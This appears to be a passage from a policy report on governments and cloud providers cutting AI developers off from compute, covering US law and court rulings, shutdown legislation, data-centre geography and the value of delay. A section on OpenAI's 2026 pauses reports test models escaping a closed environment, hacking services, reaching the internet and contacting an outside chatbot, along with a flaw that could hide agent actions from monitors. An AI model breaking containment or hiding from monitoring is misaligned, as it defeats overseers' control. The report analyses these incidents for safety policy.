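Anthropic filed lawsuits in two courts on 9 March, one over each law. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that the section was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not first given it a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity". Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

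The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered section 4713 and reached a different result. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

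National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that section 4713 was meant for hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

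For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but those contractors may still sell Anthropic compute. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

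The appeals ruling could also discourage cloud cutoffs. National Law Review warns that under the majority's reading, a software company could count as a supply-chain risk merely because it can disconnect customers who don't pay. A cloud provider that reserved the right to disconnect customers over safety would fit the same description and might risk its military contracts.

### What American law allows

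Hegseth's order relied on contractors' fear of losing military business. A president would need a legal power to compel every provider, including those with no government contracts. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority. The table shows how the main powers a president might use would apply to a developer that the government considered dangerous.

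| Law | Main power | Foreign developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings that involve foreign property or interests | Can bind all American providers at once | Weak without a foreign connection |
| Export Control Reform Act | Require licences for exports and for releasing technology to foreigners | Can restrict chips and, under the November 2026 rule, remote use | Reaches foreign users and staff, but not purely domestic work |
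| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first and allocate resources | Could redirect machines in the United States | Could redirect machines, but does not ban training |
| Sections 3252 and 4713 | Exclude a supplier from government purchases | Limited to government work | Limited to government work |

The emergency powers act would be the quickest way to cut off a foreign developer. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Treasury can then put a company on its sanctions list, and every American firm must stop dealing with it or risk prosecution. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on the same law to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a company with a Russian parent.

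The act is much harder to use against an American company training its own model on American machines. The government could cite foreign investors, or the risk that a foreign state would steal the model, as the foreign connection. The Treasury has used the act against charities based in the United States, but those cases involved alleged links to foreign terrorist groups. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a model or its answers.

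The government used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it could do so only because foreigners used them and worked on them. A developer with no foreign staff or customers could train a model without exporting anything. But a company that wanted to fight a licence requirement would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on court review of government agencies.

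The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. In principle, the government could assign a developer's cluster to military work, displacing the developer's training run. But the act is meant to get things made, and Hegseth threatened to use it for that purpose too. No court appears to have decided whether the government could use it to stop a company from computing. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

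A much older law, the Communications Act, lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A data centre could qualify because it sends and receives data over wires, but a court might well doubt that Congress meant the law to cover AI training.

Congress could back the pressure on contractors with a law. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compares Hegseth's order with section 889, a 2018 law that bars federal contractors from using equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, even in work unrelated to the government. A similar law could forbid contractors to supply compute to a particular developer. It would cover the hyperscalers that sell to the government, but not a neocloud with no federal business.

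The American government therefore has ample legal authority to order American providers to cut off a foreign developer, but no existing statute clearly authorises the same order against an American developer.

### Laws and treaties written for a shutdown

California's SB 1047 came closest to putting a shutdown duty on cloud providers. The bill would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to promptly shut down all the resources those customers were using to train or run models. It would also have required developers to be able to shut down their own models.

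The bill defined a cluster as machines that are joined by links of more than 100 gigabits a second and have a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 if a court counted their faster 8-bit speed. The duty would have covered sites suited to a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, but not eight separate sites of 12,500 chips each. The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not say when they had to do so. The state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order.

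Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it places no shutdown requirement on cluster operators.

The European Union's AI Act is in force, but it is aimed at model developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce serious risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers only control what companies may offer in Europe, the Commission can't use them to order a data centre in Texas to stop a training run. The threat of losing the European market might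 still persuade the developer to stop it.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer to dealing with the machines themselves. As introduced, it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers direct regulated firms to act against threats to national security, for example by isolating a system. The bill was written with cyberattacks in mind, so a minister could probably use it against a data centre that hackers had taken over, but it is doubtful whether it would cover a paying customer training a dangerous model there.

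US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers would have to take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced models, or pay at least $1 million a day. Like the European law, the bill puts the duty on the developer rather than the data centre.

The most far-reaching proposal is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the run in the worked examples. Countries would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into facilities that inspectors could monitor. One server with eight of Nvidia's latest chips has about 20 H100e, so the treaty would cover even the small machines that a cloud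 cutoff usually misses. The draft depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead it, and no government has adopted it.

### Where an order stops

A government can most easily enforce its orders on machines in its own territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where cloud providers' machines were in October 2023. They listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area) run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and checked which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each.

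| Place | Regions with AI chips | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 |
| Rest of the world | 39 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | 9 |

Most governments had no public cloud region on their territory, so they could ban a model but could not disconnect the machines that trained it. Only 30 countries had a region with AI chips. A British order would have reached two of the 101 regions, neither of which offered H100s, the best chips of the time. An American order would have reached fewer than a quarter of the regions, but eight of the nine with H100s.

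Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted cloud regions rather than chips, because cloud firms keep the number of chips in each region secret. Their census also leaves out Google's own chips, neoclouds and private clusters. The experts they interviewed thought American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the United States probably had an even larger share of computing power than the table suggests.

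Newer data support this conclusion. In June 2026, seven American companies owned 22 of the 24 sites outside China that had at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. Within hours, a lawful order to all seven would close nearly the whole market for a frontier-scale training run. The order could also cover clusters that developers own, such as Colossus 2, which no cloud provider can switch off. If an owner refused, the government could go to court or have the site's electricity cut off.

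The order would do much less abroad. The United States can instruct American companies about their foreign data centres, but the host country may object, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that such disputes make enforcement difficult. A Chinese company running Huawei chips in China could ignore the order, as could a small group abroad with a downloaded model and its own server.

An American developer that was refused cloud computing at home could try to continue its training run overseas. It would need a foreign host with about 100,000 available chips, and the US government could restrict the export of both the chips and the model. Few such hosts exist today. But more governments want their own large data centres, and a large site in the Gulf or Malaysia that does not depend on an American company would make an American order less effective.

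### The risk of political misuse

A government that could disconnect any AI company from every cloud could also use that power against its critics. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed about the motive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. Even if Thayer is right about this case, a later government could use the power for worse reasons.

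Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that clear procedures would limit abuse, and the case partly supports this. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to consult officials, to find in writing that no milder measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had merely asserted that no milder measure was available. Pentagon rules also assigned the risk assessment to the head of defence intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. These failures gave the judge specific grounds for striking down the decision.

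But section 4713 also requires a finding that milder measures won't work, and the exclusion under that law remains in force. Courts also take time. Anthropic waited 27 days for Lin to suspend the broad order and six months for her final ruling. Its cloud providers kept serving it in the meantime. If they had obeyed the order literally, many of its customers would probably have left before the first hearing.

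A hearing before a shutdown would give the developer time to copy a checkpoint. Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting first and holding the hearing afterwards, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government can freeze it. A checkpoint is at least as easy to move as money, so a shutdown law could allow an immediate freeze that expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it. The judge would need technical evidence that the model was dangerous, and the law would have to define "dangerous" in advance, which is difficult.

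Procedural protections don't help a cloud customer when officials act without issuing an order. Oracle reportedly gave up its planned lease to Tencent after American officials voiced concern, so Tencent had no order to challenge in court.

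## What a delay is worth

A cloud cutoff that fails to stop a determined actor may still delay it by weeks, months or, if things go badly for the actor, a couple of years. How much that helps depends on what everyone else does in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI interrupted its own training twice in the following months, although no cloud provider had refused it service. Those pauses show what a delay of a few weeks can achieve when the developer cooperates.

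OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, when the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September.

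OpenAI used the time to isolate risky programs from the internet and from its other networks, and to monitor its models more closely. Before July it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its strongest models use tools. If the system raises a top-priority alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers. OpenAI wrote that the security work as a whole had caused "great cost and delays".

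OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released the model 27 days later. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests modelled on the July incident. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so the pause can't account for all of it.

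Despite the repairs, another model used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its training environment. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the environment's few remaining outside connections, which served purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched its software and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

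Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

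Both pauses depended on OpenAI keeping access to its computers. In August, the company moved its safety work to the new, secure environments first, and in September, the search for weaknesses took a vast amount of computing power. If a provider had closed OpenAI's whole account, it would have stopped the repairs along with the training. Stopping only the dangerous run is therefore better than a full cutoff when the developer is willing to fix the problem.

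### An actor left with a third of its chips

A developer unwilling to stop would spend the delay trying to finish its training run. Suppose it is about to start a three-month run of 5 × 10^26 operations on about 160,000 H100s, and a cutoff leaves it with a third of them. The run would then take nine months, so the cutoff would delay it by six months, if the model fits on the remaining chips.

The slowdown from this cutoff can delay the run by at most six months, because it affects only the unfinished part. A cutoff halfway through a 90-day run would delay it by three months, and one on day 80 would delay it by only 20 days. If the developer has to move to other hardware, restarting the run would add further delay.

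The developer could also wait for better methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after ln 3 / ln g years a third of the chips will be enough to reach that capability in a three-month run. The wait is 12 months if g is 3, about 7 months if it is 6, and about 5 months if it is 16.

The best-known estimate of this rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a threefold saving could take 8 to 22 months if the past rate still holds.

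This rate may have risen since. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper from Epoch AI, compared models by their scores on many tests and estimated higher rates. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. A METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If the compute needed also halved twice as often, a g of 3 would become 9. A g of 16, at which the compute needed would halve every three months, is best treated as a fast case.

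A sensible developer would combine the two approaches, waiting a while for better methods and then starting a run that is still slower than the original. If it keeps a share s of its chips and waits w months, it finishes after w + (3/s) × g^(−w/12) months. The table shows the delay if it chooses the w that lets it finish soonest, compared with the three months the run would take on all its chips.

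| Chips left | Starts at once | Best plan, g = 3 | Best plan, g = 6 | Best plan, g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 6 months | 6 months | 5.7 months | 4.5 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 19 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| A hundredth | About 25 years | 44 months | 29 months | 20 months |

If an actor keeps a third of its chips, the delay is about five or six months across the wide range of plausible values for the rate g. The rate matters much more after a severe cutoff, when the actor can't succeed by starting immediately and has to rely on better methods.

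The delays could be longer than the table shows. The actor needs access to new methods, but leading developers publish fewer of theirs than they used to, and the actor's own researchers need chips for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help most in very large runs, so an actor with a small cluster would gain less. The delays could also be shorter, because the table's figures are for an actor that never replaces its lost chips. If it finds another host after two months, it loses about two months plus the time to restart.

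### How fast others catch up

A delay to one actor is worth less if someone else reaches the same capability in the meantime. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Suppose a leading company has just released a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a criminal group wants to train its own equivalent. A cutoff that leaves the group with a tenth of its chips would delay its run by 10 to 19 months if g is between 3 and 16. But after four to seven months the group could probably download an open model that is good enough for its purposes. The lag of open models therefore limits how long even a harsher cutoff could hold the group back.

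The lag could be longer for the most dangerous abilities than for ordinary test scores. Developers of open models may tune them to do well on popular tests, and nobody has shown that a downloadable model matches Claude Mythos. Governments could try to lengthen the lag, for example by asking developers not to publish the weights of models with certain abilities. That might gain more time than cutting off any single customer.

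The value of delaying a frontier developer is limited by its lead over the next company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a cutoff delayed the leader by six months and its closest rival was two months behind, the world would gain at most two months before somebody had the capability, though it might gain a little more if the rival had been copying the leader's methods or training on its outputs.

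OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company felt an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The same competition can make a delay end a commercial developer's training run altogether. If rivals were about to overtake the run, the developer would probably abandon it and use its remaining chips for a newer model.

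### What people could do with the time

Helen Toner of the research centre CSET uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that permanently preventing a capability from spreading is very hard, so society should use the buffer to prepare. In cybersecurity, for instance, defenders could use the new models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar.

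Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes a more ambitious case for delay. It argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so there was little to study. Today's models do both, and he considers them a rich source of evidence.

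Different kinds of preparation take different amounts of time. OpenAI found and fixed serious flaws in its own systems in 11 days. METR published its investigation of the July incident at the end of August. Laws take much longer. For example, the Senate still had not voted on the Remote Access Security Act ten months after the House passed it.

Repairs to other people's software can also take months, even when the fix already exists. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Users then had to install the update. A delay gives defenders time to find such flaws and distribute repairs, but it helps only if somebody does that work.

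Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how a developer might use a longer pause. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were joining them. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters, where their weights are harder to steal. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was still inadequate in January.

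Some critics think such delays are far too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate such an agreement.

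Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work would make advanced models safe, a series of delays of a few months each could provide a good part of that time. If the work takes a decade, a cloud cutoff can at most provide time to negotiate something larger.

### Rivals, hidden work and stored-up progress

Even a short delay can give rivals an advantage. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model outgrew the company's ability to control it. When it explained why, it considered what would happen if one developer paused alone. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably cost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

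A cutoff aimed at one developer also helps its rivals. If the developer was more reckless than the companies behind it, the public is safer when those companies overtake it. If the likely winner is just as careless, or is a hostile government, the cutoff may make things worse. A delay of a few weeks would use up only a small part of the 6-to-12-month lead over China. A company can sometimes keep selling its products during a pause. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, while it was postponing its next training run.

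A developer might also continue its work unobserved. The blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither Anthropic's original start date nor any proof that the company had moved it. The blog accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. An unwilling developer would be harder to monitor, since after a public refusal it might choose a host that checks its customers less closely or spread its work across several small ones.

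Satellites can reveal a frontier-scale cluster, but not what it is computing. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to admit them, but this helps only with companies that let them in. A cloud provider could instead let a suspect customer keep using some chips, which would delay the customer less than a full cutoff but let the provider learn more about what the customer was doing.

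Progress can also build up during a pause and arrive all at once. If methods improve threefold a year and the largest clusters keep growing 3.3-fold, a developer that waits six months can start a run with about three times the effective compute of the one it postponed. After six weeks, the increase would be about 30%. Smaller experiments usually continue during a pause, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's experiments will make up for part, but by no means all, of its six-week delay.

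This kind of pause doesn't normally put the developer ahead of where it would have been without one, since chips and methods would have improved anyway. But the developer may skip the models in between, which would have given people a chance to notice problems while they were still small. Regulators could reduce that risk by limiting the size of the first training run after a pause. A developer that has lost its cloud provider is also less likely to benefit from the pause, because the new chips go to other customers.

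Anthropic has introduced a rule to slow this build-up. After training a new frontier model, the company waits 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones, though safety work can start at once. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Even if Anthropic worked at half speed without the new model, a 14-day wait would set it back only a week, and a 90-day wait a month and a half. The actual setback would be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model.

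### When a short delay is decisive

A delay prevents a particular harm only if it gives defenders the extra time they need. Suppose a group will be able to attack a bank's software in 30 days, and the bank needs 60 days to repair it. A cutoff that delays the group by 45 days prevents the attack, while one that delays it by 20 days only postpones it. If the bank needed two years, both cutoffs would only postpone the attack, and if it had already finished the repair, it would need neither cutoff.

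A short delay is most valuable when someone is close to finishing a specific task. Engineers may be testing a patch, police may be about to arrest the people behind an attack, or a judge may need a week to decide whether a shutdown is lawful. A few days may also be enough to secure a model's weights before a thief copies them. In these cases, a host has good reason to refuse service even if it expects the customer to find another host within a month.

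The timing of a cutoff matters as much as the length of the delay. Early in a training run, a cutoff can set an actor back months and give others time to find out what it is doing. In the final week, it sets the actor back days. Once training is over and the actor has copied the model, a cutoff gives defenders only the time the actor needs to rent another server.

Delay is also worth little when many others already have the capability, or when nobody plans to use the time. Six months would be a long time for a software company rushing to fix a known flaw, but a government that has not decided what to do about dangerous AI could easily let six months pass without adding any protection.
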